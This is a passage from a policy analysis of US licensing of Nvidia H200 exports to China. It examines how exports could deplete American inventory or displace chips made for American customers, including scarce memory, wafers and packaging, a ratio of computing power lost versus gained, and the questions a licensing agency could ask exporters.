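IFP argues that a price difference can cause diversion even when chips are plentiful. In its example, Nvidia has 950,000 H200s and may export 780,000, which leaves 170,000 in the United States. American customers could still lose out if Nvidia charged them more than the $27,000 it charged Chinese buyers. IFP notes that the GAIN AI Act's ban on better terms for foreign buyers addressed this problem.

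The hospital and the university show why a price difference alone is not enough to establish that an export deprived an American customer. The hospital pays $5,000 more per chip than the retailer in Hangzhou, or $250,000 more for its 50 chips. It may have reason to complain, but it has the chips. On a literal reading of IFP's wording, it would still count as a victim of diversion because it could not buy at the Chinese price.

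The university goes without, but the export is not necessarily the cause. If 150 unsold chips remain after the shipment, Nvidia could sell the university 100 of them the next day. The export deprives the university only if the chips run out or if Chinese demand lets Nvidia keep its American price high. The $18,000 scenario showed that the second effect is real, but an agency would find it very hard to measure.

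IFP also multiplied the gap between the Chinese price and American online prices by 950,000 chips, which gave about $3 billion to $7 billion. Americans would save that much if they bought the entire stock at the Chinese price. Nobody expects them to buy that many, so the figure is little help to an agency in judging depletion.

Even the export price is hard to interpret. The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* reports that H200s imported into the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff. If Nvidia paid the tariff on the full $27,000, it would keep $20,250. An American offer of $22,000 would then be worth more to Nvidia than the Chinese buyer's, but would not count under IFP's test. Nvidia said in August that its Hopper shipments were lowering its profit margins, which suggests that the sales were less lucrative than the headline price implies. Discounts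 for large orders complicate the comparison in the other direction, because a retailer buying 800 chips would normally pay less per chip than a university buying 100.

### How to count orders that have not arrived

The January rule protects "new orders" as well as existing ones, but an exporter cannot fill a new order with chips it has already shipped abroad. In the example, the software company in Texas would pay only $25,000 per chip in April, so it does not affect a sale at $27,000. Rents jump in late May, and by June the company would pay $30,000 each for 200 chips. If Nvidia has already shipped 800 to Hangzhou and sold 150 to the hospital and the university, only 50 are left.

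IFP's suggested questions for exporters cover formal inquiries from the past six months and demand that could emerge "in the near term". Some time limit is necessary because an American customer might eventually buy almost any chip, and holding stock costs money. Over a six-year useful life, a $27,000 chip loses an average of $375 in value a month. Holding 800 of them for six months would cost Nvidia about $1.8 million, or 8% of their sale price.

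A reasonable limit on how far ahead to count American demand is the time it takes to get a newer chip. If the lead time for a B200 is five months, an American who will need computing power in nine months can order a B200 now and does not need Nvidia to save an H200, but one who will need it in two months cannot get a B200 in time. The period would lengthen during a shortage, when old stock matters more to people who cannot get new chips. An agency could count funded plans and written inquiries for that period and ignore vaguer interest.

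Shipping in batches would also help. If Nvidia sent 160 chips a month to Hangzhou starting in April, it would have shipped 320 by the end of May. After supplying the hospital and the university, it would still have 530 in the warehouse when the software company ordered in June.

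## When does making a chip for export displace one for an American customer?

Most of the H200s that Chinese companies had ordered by January 2026 would have needed new production, which could delay American orders for other chips.

IFP proposes three conditions for deciding whether this has happened, and all of them must hold.

- Shared input: the export order and American orders compete for at least one of the same manufacturing inputs.
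- Shortage: at least one of those shared inputs is scarce.
- American alternative: the inputs used for the export would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

The conditions need to hold for the same input, and that input must be the one delaying the American chips. If the Ohio university's B200s are late because of an HBM shortage, making an export chip that uses only spare wafers does not delay them further.

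### Which inputs the H200 shares with other chips

IFP distinguishes two kinds of rivalry between chip models. In unit rivalry, two models need the same finished part, so a part used in one can't be used in the other. In capacity rivalry, they need different parts made on largely the same equipment. IFP sets the threshold for "largely" at about 70%, which it calls a soft boundary.

| Input | What the H200 uses | Unit rivals | Capacity rivals |
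|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC's 4N process | None | Blackwell, AMD's MI325X, and 3-nanometer chips such as Rubin |
| HBM | Six stacks of HBM3e, each eight dies high | Nvidia's B200, AMD's MI325X, Google's TPU v7 | Chips with 12-high HBM3e, such as Amazon's Trainium3, or with the newer HBM4, such as Rubin |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | AMD's MI355X, Google's TPU v7 | Blackwell and Rubin, which use CoWoS-L |

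Memory stacks are the clearest case of a part that could go into either a chip for export or one for an American customer. Nvidia can put the same 8-high HBM3e stack into an H200 or a B200, and it can switch between them without TSMC or the memory maker changing anything. An H200 order could therefore affect B200 customers quickly.

Capacity rivalry works more slowly, because a supplier has to change what it makes. The H200's 4N process and Blackwell's 4NP both belong to TSMC's 5-nanometer family and run on the same main tools, with different settings for things like temperature and pressure. TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process differs more, but IFP cites TSMC as saying that its advanced processes share 85% to 90% of their tools. TSMC uses this overlap to convert older lines to newer processes, so a long run of H200s could delay a conversion that would have produced Rubins.

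How much an exported chip competes for memory with one for an American customer depends on the memory supplier. SK Hynix and Micron, which together have close to 80% of the HBM market, each make their HBM3e and HBM4 dies on the same process. Samsung uses a different process for its HBM4 dies, so an H200 with Samsung memory competes less directly with a Rubin. The bottleneck may also come after the dies are finished. According to IFP, a shortage of the machines that bond dies into stacks limits SK Hynix's output at least as much as a shortage of wafers does.

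CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L packaging differ mainly in the layer of wiring under the chips. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon, while CoWoS-L sets small silicon bridges in an organic material. They share equipment for cutting and bonding, and in early 2025 Nvidia announced that it would move CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L for Blackwell.

Large customers reserve advanced wafer capacity two to three years ahead and negotiate memory supplies 6 to 12 months ahead. IFP therefore expects competition for capacity to matter more if H200 production is sustained than if it is brief. This distinction has become more important since IFP wrote in March, because fewer American orders need the H200's exact memory as customers move to newer Nvidia chips. Blackwell Ultra uses 12-high stacks and Rubin uses HBM4. An H200 made in late 2026 still competes with these chips for dies and equipment, but a small order is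 less likely to delay them immediately.

### How scarce the shared inputs were in 2026

TSMC's statement that demand was three times supply was about its 3-nanometer wafers, which the H200 does not use. Better evidence for the H200's process comes from industry sources, who told IFP that TSMC's 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer lines would be fully booked through at least the first half of 2026. Some customers were reportedly offering double the normal price.

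Memory supply was at least as tight. The HBM makers had sold out through 2026, and Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand for memory. Nvidia reportedly planned to cut production of some gaming chips by 30% to 40% to free memory for AI chips. TSMC could not give Google all the CoWoS packaging capacity Google wanted in late 2025. Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's expected output.

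By autumn 2026 the evidence of scarcity was stronger for wafers than for packaging. On an October 15 call, TSMC's finance chief said that demand for CoWoS packaging remained strong and that the company would work to ensure there was enough of it (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). That was milder than a year earlier, when the company called packaging "very tight" and sold out. Wafers still looked scarce, at least for the newest chips. Strong demand had led TSMC to add another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, according to a Chinese account of the same call (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026).

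Nvidia provided the most recent evidence on memory. Its commitments to buy components and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, which it attributed mainly to multiyear memory agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A company has little reason to commit for years to a part that it can easily buy when it needs it. Nvidia also said that demand still exceeded supply, and it raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from about 70% to 75%, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity. This is consistent with its sales depending on how much it can get made.

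Together, these statements make it very likely that the shortage condition held throughout 2026. Memory is probably the first input to check when judging an H200 order in late 2026.

### How Nvidia started, stopped and restarted production

Nvidia planned from the start to supply H200 chips to China from both existing stock and new production. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* describes a plan to fill the first orders, for 40,000 to 80,000 chips, from stock. Nvidia also told Chinese clients that it would add production capacity and take orders for it in the second quarter of 2026. It was in talks with TSMC to expand output, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia plans H200 production ramp at TSMC*.

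Production started earlier than that. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in January that the company had "fired up our supply chain" for the H200. By early March it had made about 250,000, though Beijing had still not approved imports in any quantity. The Financial Times then reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin (The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*). Another source in Taiwan partly attributed the switch to "a supply shortage of the more advanced products" (quoted in All About Industries' *Nvidia reportedly halts production of AI chips for China*).

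IFP treats the switch as direct evidence for the American-alternative condition, because it shows what Nvidia did with the capacity once it stopped making H200s. TrendForce, a market research firm, says companies such as OpenAI and Google wanted Vera Rubin systems. The evidence is good, but it comes from anonymous sources, and TSMC cannot turn a half-finished H200 wafer into a Rubin. Nvidia may have moved its packaging slots, its future wafer starts, or the 5-nanometer capacity that Vera Rubin systems also use to Rubin production. In each case, the Rubins would have arrived some time after H200 production stopped.

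The halt lasted a couple of weeks. In mid-March Huang said that Nvidia had purchase orders from Chinese customers and approval from both governments, and was restarting production. Colette Kress, the finance chief, said that the US government had approved only a small number of H200s and that Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them (RTTNews (2026)). That month, Huang also forecast at least $1 trillion in sales of Blackwells and Rubins through 2027 and said "we are going to be short".

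Nvidia probably did not need the new chips. TrendForce noted in March that existing stock would be enough if governments approved only limited orders, which is roughly what happened. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report by The Information that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Nvidia had as many as 950,000 in March, so it could have supplied all of these without making more.

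The 250,000 chips used 1.5 million memory stacks, at six per chip, but relatively few wafers. The H200's logic die covers 814 square millimeters, so about 60 fit on a wafer, and 250,000 chips would need a little over 4,000 wafers before allowing for defects. That is 2% to 3% of the 140,000 to 200,000 wafers a month that TSMC was expected to be able to start on its 3-nanometer process alone by the end of 2026. IFP's test has no minimum size, so even a small displacement satisfies it, but an official deciding how much weight to give the wafers should know that the memory mattered more.

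### Booked capacity and extra capacity

Which Americans wait depends on where Nvidia gets the capacity for its H200s. IFP compares two cases.

In one case, Nvidia uses wafers, memory and packaging it has already reserved. Each H200 replaces another chip Nvidia would have made, most likely a Blackwell or a Rubin. Every major American cloud company and AI laboratory buys those chips, so any of them could wait longer. xAI, which relies almost entirely on Nvidia, would have few alternatives. Nvidia decides which chips to make and has records showing what it gave up.

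In the other case, Nvidia reserves additional capacity for the Chinese orders. This displaces no one if the suppliers have room, but if they are full, the capacity comes from other chip designers. Google might receive fewer TPUs through Broadcom, which would affect laboratories that rent them, including Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and AMD could lose capacity for their AI chips, and if Apple lost capacity, iPhone buyers would wait longer. TSMC and the memory makers decide whose orders to cut, and Nvidia might not find out.

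Both cases may have applied in early 2026. Nvidia's talks with TSMC about expanding output suggest that it wanted extra capacity, while the switch to Vera Rubin shows that it controlled at least some of the capacity it was using. *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (December 2025), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, concluded that additional Chinese demand "competes directly with existing customers". TechInsights expected that Nvidia might be able to raise prices enough to cover the government's 25% share, so American buyers could have faced higher prices as well as longer waits.

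The distinction is harder to draw when a company books capacity years ahead without deciding what to make with it. TSMC says that customers who reserve capacity early do not order particular products until much later. If Nvidia reserves packaging for 2028 and Google gets less as a result, Google's loss occurs when Nvidia makes the reservation, perhaps a year before anyone knows whether the capacity will go to H200s or Rubins. Exports cause that loss only if Nvidia would have reserved less without its Chinese customers.

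Nvidia's recent bookings probably do not depend on customers in China. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 excludes data center computing revenue from China. If Nvidia resumed making H200s for China, it would most likely use capacity it had reserved for other products, and its American customers would wait.

### Why the date of manufacture matters

By the time BIS reviews a license application, an H200 built for China may already be in a warehouse. An official who asks only whether an American customer wants that chip now will overlook a Blackwell chip that was not made earlier because its memory went into the H200.

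Each test should be applied at the time when the harm would occur, and a chip can pass one test and fail the other. For capacity displacement, that time is when the supplier committed the inputs, and the test is what it would otherwise have made. For inventory depletion, it is when the chip leaves the country, and the test is whether an American would have bought it.

| H200s | Did making them for export displace American chips? | Would exporting them deplete American stock? |
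|---|---|---|
| The 700,000 in stock in late 2025 | Probably not, because Nvidia had little prospect of selling them to China when it made them | Weak evidence in March 2026, stronger after May |
| The 250,000 made in early 2026 | Very probably, because Nvidia made them for China during a shortage | The same as for older chips, if Americans would buy them |
| Any made after the March restart | Probably, though the link to newer chips is less direct | The same |
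| Chips made in some future year on idle lines | No, even if a shortage develops before export | Depends on demand at the time of export |

TSMC's packaging lines were also full in 2025, so the older H200s may have used capacity that could have gone into Blackwells. But Nvidia chose to make them for its ordinary business, before exports to China were a realistic prospect, so a later export license did not cause that choice.

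Since old and new H200s are identical, Nvidia could ship the old ones first and describe its exports as existing stock. All 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could fit that description, because Nvidia had 700,000 before the new production began. Yet the 250,000 newer chips would still have used memory and wafers because of Chinese orders, even if they never left the warehouse. Officials should therefore consider why Nvidia made more chips, as well as which chips it exported.

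A single date may not be enough to determine whether making a chip for export displaced one for an American customer. If Nvidia had stored finished logic dies since 2024 and added memory to them in February 2026, the resulting H200s would have used scarce memory but no wafers from 2026. An agency would need to know when Nvidia's suppliers committed each input.

IFP would check for displacement starting with chips made in early January 2026. That is slightly late on IFP's own evidence, because it thinks Nvidia probably began increasing production in December. Trump's December 8 announcement is a better starting point, since it gave Nvidia a reason to make more H200s for China.

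Refusing a license for finished H200s cannot recover the Blackwells that could have been made instead, but it can make exporters more careful. Companies that expect BIS to count displacement will tend to apply for a license before ordering wafers, which could add up to 90 days, the limit for a license decision, to a Chinese customer's wait. This policy may also leave some finished H200s unsold even though no American customer wants them.

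The two harms should also not be added together, because each is measured against a different alternative and neither alternative would have served both customers. Suppose Nvidia makes 100 H200s in January with memory meant for the university's B200s. In June the software company in Texas offers the export price for all 100, but Nvidia ships them to Hangzhou. Both American customers have lost out. If Nvidia had never made the H200s, the university would have had its B200s on time, but the software company would still have had no H200s to buy. If BIS had refused the license in June, the software company would have got its chips, but the university would still have waited.

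### The case that H200 production displaces little

During the debate over the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, which disputes the American-alternative condition. In terms of production, the claim is sound for the first shipments, which Nvidia planned to take from stock, because a chip made long before the order uses no new capacity.

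Nvidia's claim is much harder to defend for the chips made in 2026. Discussing new export restrictions in November, Kress told investors that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong" (NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*). If Nvidia can lose foreign customers without losing much revenue because others are waiting for its products, then serving the foreign customers must have kept others waiting. Those others need not all have been American, but IFP relies on an estimate that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, which makes it very likely that some were. A list of actual orders would be better evidence than the location of installed chips. A narrower version of the claim could still be true. Nvidia may have delivered every confirmed American order on the promised date while quoting later dates to anyone who ordered after the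 Chinese companies did.

Outsourcing makes it uncertain whether packaging meets the shared-input condition. Amkor, which reportedly packaged most of the H200s for China, had an agreement to use TSMC's CoWoS technology. IFP accepts that the outsourcing probably eased the pressure on TSMC's own lines, but notes that Amkor's capacity is unknown. If Amkor had spare capacity, packaging H200s there did not reduce the packaging available to American customers.

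Nvidia's later spending suggests that Amkor did not have spare capacity for long. Nvidia agreed in July to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging and testing in Arizona, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*. A further agreement in October raised its commitments to Amkor to nearly $3 billion. Nvidia evidently wants Amkor's lines for its other chips too. In any case, the argument removes only packaging from the list of shared inputs, since an H200 finished at Amkor still contains a TSMC die and six stacks of HBM.

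A similar argument is that the H200 does not compete with the newest chips for wafers because it uses an older process. This has some force for Rubin's main dies, which TSMC makes on its 3-nanometer process, and a single small order of H200s is unlikely to have delayed them. It has much less force for Blackwell, whose process belongs to the same family as the H200's. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026), a Taiwanese investment magazine's account of the October call, reports that TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer equipment to support 3-nanometer production. TSMC's 5-nanometer family fell from 36% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 28% in the third. That decline could mean that older lines are emptying, but the share would also fall if TSMC was moving the tools elsewhere or if newer chips were selling faster.

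The argument that applies best to the long run concerns the shortage condition. It holds that Chinese orders help pay for new factories. If extra demand leads suppliers to build more, exports eventually create some of the capacity they use, and American customers might end up with more chips than they would have had otherwise. Two million H200s at $27,000 each would bring in $54 billion, enough to influence suppliers' plans. Nvidia already uses its revenue to pay some suppliers in advance so that they can expand sooner.

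The actual sales were far smaller. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper products in the quarter to October, only about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia's supply commitments grew by $111 billion in the same three months. American demand already gave suppliers plenty of reason to expand, and they were limited by how quickly they could build.

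New capacity also takes years to arrive. TSMC's second Arizona factory is due to begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027 and the additional 3-nanometer factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028, according to 张. Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026) gives later dates for other Nvidia suppliers. Kinsus, which makes the base layers that chips sit on, is aiming for the third quarter of 2028, and the packaging company SPIL expects its new lines for Nvidia by mid-2029. IFP reports that neither SK Hynix nor Micron will reach mass production at its new HBM factories before 2027. Samsung planned to expand HBM capacity by nearly 50% by the end of 2026, but mostly for HBM4, and it has only about a fifth of the market. Factories that Chinese orders helped to finance might therefore benefit a customer who orders a chip in 2029, but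 they would not help the university waiting for its B200s in 2026.

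## How much computing power does the displacement cost?

The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made for China in early 2026 used memory that could have gone into B200s. A B200 is much faster than an H200, so American customers could lose more computing power than China gains. IFP estimates that they lose about 1.7 times as much as China gains for each new H200.

### How IFP gets to 1.7

IFP assumes that HBM is the scarce input and that suppliers cannot make more of it, so every stack used in an H200 is unavailable for another chip. An H200 uses six stacks and a B200 uses eight of the same type.

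6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 B200s displaced by each H200

Making 100,000 H200s would therefore displace 75,000 B200s. The next step is to compare the chips' peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second.

0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 lost by American customers

1 × 1,979 = 1,979 gained by China

3,375 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

On these assumptions, the 250,000 H200s displaced 187,500 B200s. Epoch AI's sales data imply that Nvidia sold about 888,000 Blackwells in the third quarter of 2025, so the loss would equal about 19 days of sales at that rate.

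IFP applies the ratio to "every H200 exported", but the calculation works only for H200s made during a shortage. Exporting a chip from old stock adds to China's computing power without using any new memory. If half of a shipment came from old stock, the average ratio for the shipment would be about 0.85.

### A general formula

The ratio of American loss to Chinese gain is the product of four numbers:

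- the share of the H200's scarce inputs that would otherwise have gone into other chips
- the share of those other chips that customers would have used in the United States
- the number of other chips displaced by each H200
- the speed of each displaced chip relative to an H200.

IFP's result corresponds to 1 × 1 × 0.75 × 2.27, or about 1.7. This is an upper bound for the B200 at these speeds, because neither share can exceed 1 and an H200 cannot use up more than six stacks. IFP describes its figures as "maximum potential trade-offs".

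The assumption that every displaced chip would have served Americans conflicts with IFP's own estimate that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If 75% of the displaced chips would have served Americans, the ratio falls to 1.28. The other quarter of the loss would fall outside the United States, perhaps on a cloud company in Japan.

At a ratio of 1.28, the American loss exceeds China's gain only if more than about 78% of the inputs are displaced (1 ÷ 1.28). Suppose memory makers respond to Chinese orders by running their lines harder, and the extra output supplies 30 of every 100 H200s. The other 70 displace American and foreign chips, so the American loss is about 90% of China's gain (0.70 × 1.28).

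Nvidia told Reuters that licensed H200 sales to China "will have no impact" on its ability to supply American customers, which implies a displaced share of zero. However, the evidence of scarcity suggests that the share was much closer to 100% for new production, though nobody outside the supply chain can say whether it was above 78%.

The table shows how the ratio changes with the scarce input and the measure of performance. The last column assumes that 75% of the displaced chips would have served American users.

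| Comparison with the B200 | B200s displaced per H200 | B200 performance relative to H200 | Ratio if all would serve US users | Ratio if 75% would | Displaced share at which loss equals gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory is scarce, 8-bit speed (IFP's case) | 0.75 | 2.27 | 1.71 | 1.28 | 78% |
| The same, with a faster version of the B200 | 0.75 | 2.53 | 1.89 | 1.42 | 70% |
| Logic dies are scarce, 8-bit speed | 0.5 | 2.27 | 1.14 | 0.85 | Loss is always smaller |
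| Memory is scarce, memory bandwidth | 0.75 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.94 | Loss is always smaller |
| Memory is scarce, 4-bit speed on the B200 only | 0.75 | 4.55 | 3.41 | 2.56 | 39% |

### If logic dies are scarce too

An H200 contains one logic die, and a B200 contains two of roughly the same size. If wafers were the only limit, each H200 would displace half a B200, and the ratio would be about 1.14 before any allowance for customers abroad. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) likewise observes that a Blackwell wafer yields more computing power than a Hopper wafer.

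IFP's argument that memory, wafers and packaging were all short in 2026 is in tension with treating only one of them as the scarce input. Not making 100,000 H200s would free 600,000 memory stacks and 100,000 dies. Nvidia would need all of those stacks to make 75,000 B200s, but it would also need 150,000 dies. If it could not get the other 50,000 dies, it could make only 50,000 B200s, leaving 200,000 stacks for someone else.

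Nvidia could probably get the extra dies. At about 60 to a wafer, 50,000 dies take fewer than 1,000 wafers, a small number for TSMC even in a shortage. The 0.75 figure is therefore plausible for an order of this size, but less so for one of two million H200s, which would need about 17,000 extra wafers. A packaging shortage would probably also lower the ratio, because the B200 package is larger than the H200's and fewer fit on a packaging wafer.

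### What peak speed leaves out

Published speeds for the B200 differ, seemingly because the chip comes in different versions. Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.53 H100s, which implies 5,000 trillion operations a second, not 4,500. IFP's 2025 study gives 5,000 for the Blackwells in Nvidia's large GB200 systems, while its figure for a server with eight B200s works out to 4,500 each. At the higher speed, the upper bound is about 1.9.

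Other differences come from how companies count operations. TechInsights lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations a second, exactly twice IFP's figure, because it assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. The chip can do this only for suitable models. The B200's figure of 4,500 doesn't include this assumption, so comparing the two would give a ratio of 0.85 and wrongly suggest that the United States loses less than China gains.

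The B200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at about 9,000 trillion operations a second, while the H200 cannot go below 8 bits. Counting that speed in full doubles the ratio to about 3.4. However, IFP reported in December 2025 that AI companies were not yet getting the extra speed from 4-bit arithmetic in training. When running finished models, an H200 can store a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which gives it much of the same benefit. The 3.4 figure is therefore better read as a sign that the ratio could grow as software changes than as an estimate of the loss in 2026.

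TPP avoids this problem because its weighting by bit length gives the B200 the same score at 4 bits as at 8.

Speed of calculation matters most in training and in reading a user's prompt. To write a reply, a model has to read its weights from memory again for each new word or part of a word, so its speed often depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the logic die. IFP's figures for eight-chip servers imply 4.8 terabytes a second for each H200 and 8 for each B200. The B200 has more memory stacks, however, so its bandwidth per stack is only 1.25 times the H200's. If 75% of the displaced B200s would have served Americans, the United States would lose slightly less bandwidth than China gained.

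Memory capacity hardly changes, because both chips use the same memory stacks. Six stacks provide about as much memory in an H200 as they would in a B200, so using them in the H200 shifts that capacity from one customer to another.

Networking, however, raises the estimate. Nvidia connects up to 72 Blackwells so that they work almost as one machine, but it sells H200s in connected groups of eight. This matters for large "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parts and spread those parts over many chips. Industry experts told IFP that H200s in groups of eight do 2.5 to 5 times less work per dollar than Blackwells on such models at typical commercial speeds. B200s also cost more than H200s, so the gap per chip is larger. An American company waiting for Blackwells to run one of these models could lose well over 1.7 times what a Chinese company gains.

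### Other companies' chips

If Nvidia secures extra memory for its Chinese orders, other chip designers may lose out instead of Nvidia's own customers. IFP estimates that for each new H200, the United States would lose nearly twice as much computing power as China gains if the displaced chips are AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and about 2.6 times as much if they are Microsoft's Maia 200. It cautions that the comparison with the H200 is only approximate because AMD and Amazon report speeds in MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which small groups of numbers share a scaling factor. Epoch AI's data give almost the same result for the MI355X, which counts as about 2.54 H100s. Displacing 0.75 of these chips per H200 gives a ratio of 1.9.

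These ratios are probably too high for a different reason. IFP counts memory stacks, but all three chips use stacks of 12 memory dies, while the H200 uses stacks of eight. An H200's six stacks contain 48 dies, enough for only four of the taller stacks. If memory makers are short of dies or of the machines that bond them, each ratio should fall by a third, to about 1.3 for the MI355X and Trainium3 and 1.7 for the Maia 200. The same correction applies to Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra but not to the B200, which uses the same stacks as the H200.

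### The objection that there is no trade-off

In *Export Controls*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues that H200 exports do not reduce the computing power available to Americans. He says the H200 and Vera Rubin use different manufacturing processes, memory and packaging, so there is "no practical way to shift production" between them. If he is right, the displaced share is zero and Americans lose no computing power, whatever the relative speed of the chips.

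Howell is right that Nvidia cannot put an H200's memory stacks into a Rubin, but he does not discuss the B200, which uses the same stacks and is the basis for the 1.7 figure. Even for Rubin, his conclusion is too strong, because the same equipment can make different finished parts. He also writes that Nvidia is prioritizing capacity for newer chips, which would be unnecessary if those chips shared no capacity with the H200.

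His argument is stronger now that Nvidia's customers have moved from the B200 to Blackwell Ultra and Rubin. For a short run of H200s in late 2026, the displaced share is probably well below 1. A new estimate would need to use the newer chips' speeds and memory rather than reuse the 1.7 figure.

### Delayed chips and lost chips

IFP describes the 75,000 B200s as delayed in one sentence, but calls them "lost B200 production" in a calculation that treats the loss as permanent. Whether the chips are delayed or permanently lost can affect the result more than any other assumption.

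If the B200s arrive seven months late and each chip works for six years, American customers lose seven of 72 months of use, about 10%, while China gets the full six years from its H200s. Measured in computing power multiplied by time, the American loss is about 0.17 times China's gain, compared with 1.7 times when measured in computing power alone.

However, Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022. A B200 that arrives seven months late therefore provides half the share of that capacity that it would have provided on time. If a chip's value is proportional to that share, the delay halves its value, and the ratio is about 0.85.

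Delaying one chip can also delay others. If Nvidia builds the university's B200s in the next slot, the customer who had that slot has to wait, and so on down the queue. Total output stays 75,000 B200s lower until suppliers have room to catch up. Nvidia expects the shortage to last until at least January 2028, so an H200 made in January 2026 could deprive American customers of two years of computing power, even if no customer waits more than a few weeks. The ratio would be about 0.57 by time in use and about 1.5 by share of world capacity, close to IFP's figure.

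By the same reasoning, China gains less if its chips arrive late. Measured as a share of world capacity, an H200 that Nvidia finished in January 2026 and that was still in a Hong Kong warehouse in December had lost about two-thirds of its value. China had gained nothing from it by then, although any American loss had begun when Nvidia used the memory. A ratio that counts a finished chip as a Chinese gain does not account for this delay.

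### The effect on the US lead

The United States starts with far more computing power than China, so each chip changes its total by a smaller percentage. Displacement therefore does not necessarily narrow the US lead more than the exports themselves do, even though the US loss is 1.7 times as large as China's gain.

Suppose again that the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million. If China receives 250,000 new H200s and Americans lose no chips, the US lead falls from 10 to 1 to about 8.9 to 1. If Americans also lose 187,500 B200s, or about 426,000 H100-equivalents, the lead falls to about 8.7 to 1, and about 85% of that decline comes from China's gain.

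Such a gain matters because China's domestic production is small. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, estimates that Huawei would produce only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026, even on very generous assumptions. According to IFP, H200 exports up to the volume cap would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. An official mainly concerned with the US lead would therefore learn more from the number of chips going to China than from a better estimate of displacement. For an American company waiting for B200s, the displaced chips matter most.

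## How can a licensing agency establish diversion before approving an export?

BIS needs information about Nvidia's orders, its customers' budgets and TSMC's production schedule to judge whether an H200 sale would leave American buyers short of chips, and no single company has all of it. IFP wrote two lists of questions for BIS, one about chips in stock and one about factory capacity, and marked the questions an exporter cannot answer.

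IFP would treat diversion as more likely if Americans want the chips at or below the export price and cannot get them, if the shared inputs are scarce, and if refusing the export would free those inputs for American customers. A reviewer would not need to find that all of these conditions hold.

### Questions about chips in stock

| What IFP would ask | Who has the answer |
|---|---|
| How many of the chips are in the United States, how many are in production, and how do current lead times compare with the past 24 months? | The applicant |
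| Which American orders are unfilled, and how do American prices over the past six months compare with the Chinese price? | The applicant |
| Which Americans have inquired in the past six months, and would they buy at the Chinese price? | The applicant has the inquiries, but only the customers know what they would pay |
| Would filling the export order make Americans wait longer? | The applicant for its own products, its suppliers for other companies' products |
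| Where would American buyers install the chips, and whom would the chips serve? | The customers |

BIS can check most of the applicant's answers by counting chips in warehouses and reading contracts. Finding out what Americans would pay is harder. The Ohio university would have paid $28,000 for an H200 but did not order one at $32,000, so Nvidia's files might contain only an inquiry and a quote. IFP would ask the exporter whether Americans would buy at the Chinese price and, if not, what evidence it has. Nvidia could truthfully reply that it does not know. BIS would then have to ask the university or require Nvidia to offer it the chips at $27,000.

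An exporter could also influence the answers in advance. If it raised its American price seven months before applying, the six-month comparison would show a steady price and few orders. It could also write a high price into the Chinese contract and give the money back through free servers or a discount on a later purchase, making American buyers appear unwilling to match the offer. BIS would need to see quotes that did not lead to sales and any side agreements with the Chinese buyer.

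IFP's questions about stock cover only chips in the United States, but an exporter might keep its stock in Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200. They also leave out when the chips were made, so an exporter could present chips made for China in February 2026 as old inventory. Production records for each batch would reveal this, because they show when TSMC started the wafers and when the memory arrived.

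### Questions about factory capacity

| What IFP would ask | Who has the answer |
|---|---|
| Does the chip share wafers, memory or packaging with similar or better chips for Americans? | The applicant for its own chips, other designers or market research firms for the rest |
| Are those inputs scarce, and has the applicant committed all the capacity it has under contract? | The applicant for its contracts, TSMC and the HBM makers for the wider shortage |
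| What would the inputs make if the export did not go ahead? | The applicant for capacity it would keep, TSMC and the HBM makers for capacity it would give up |
| Would the export lengthen American lead times? | The applicant for its own customers, TSMC and other suppliers for everyone else |
| Would it delay the conversion of factory lines to a newer process within 24 months? | TSMC |

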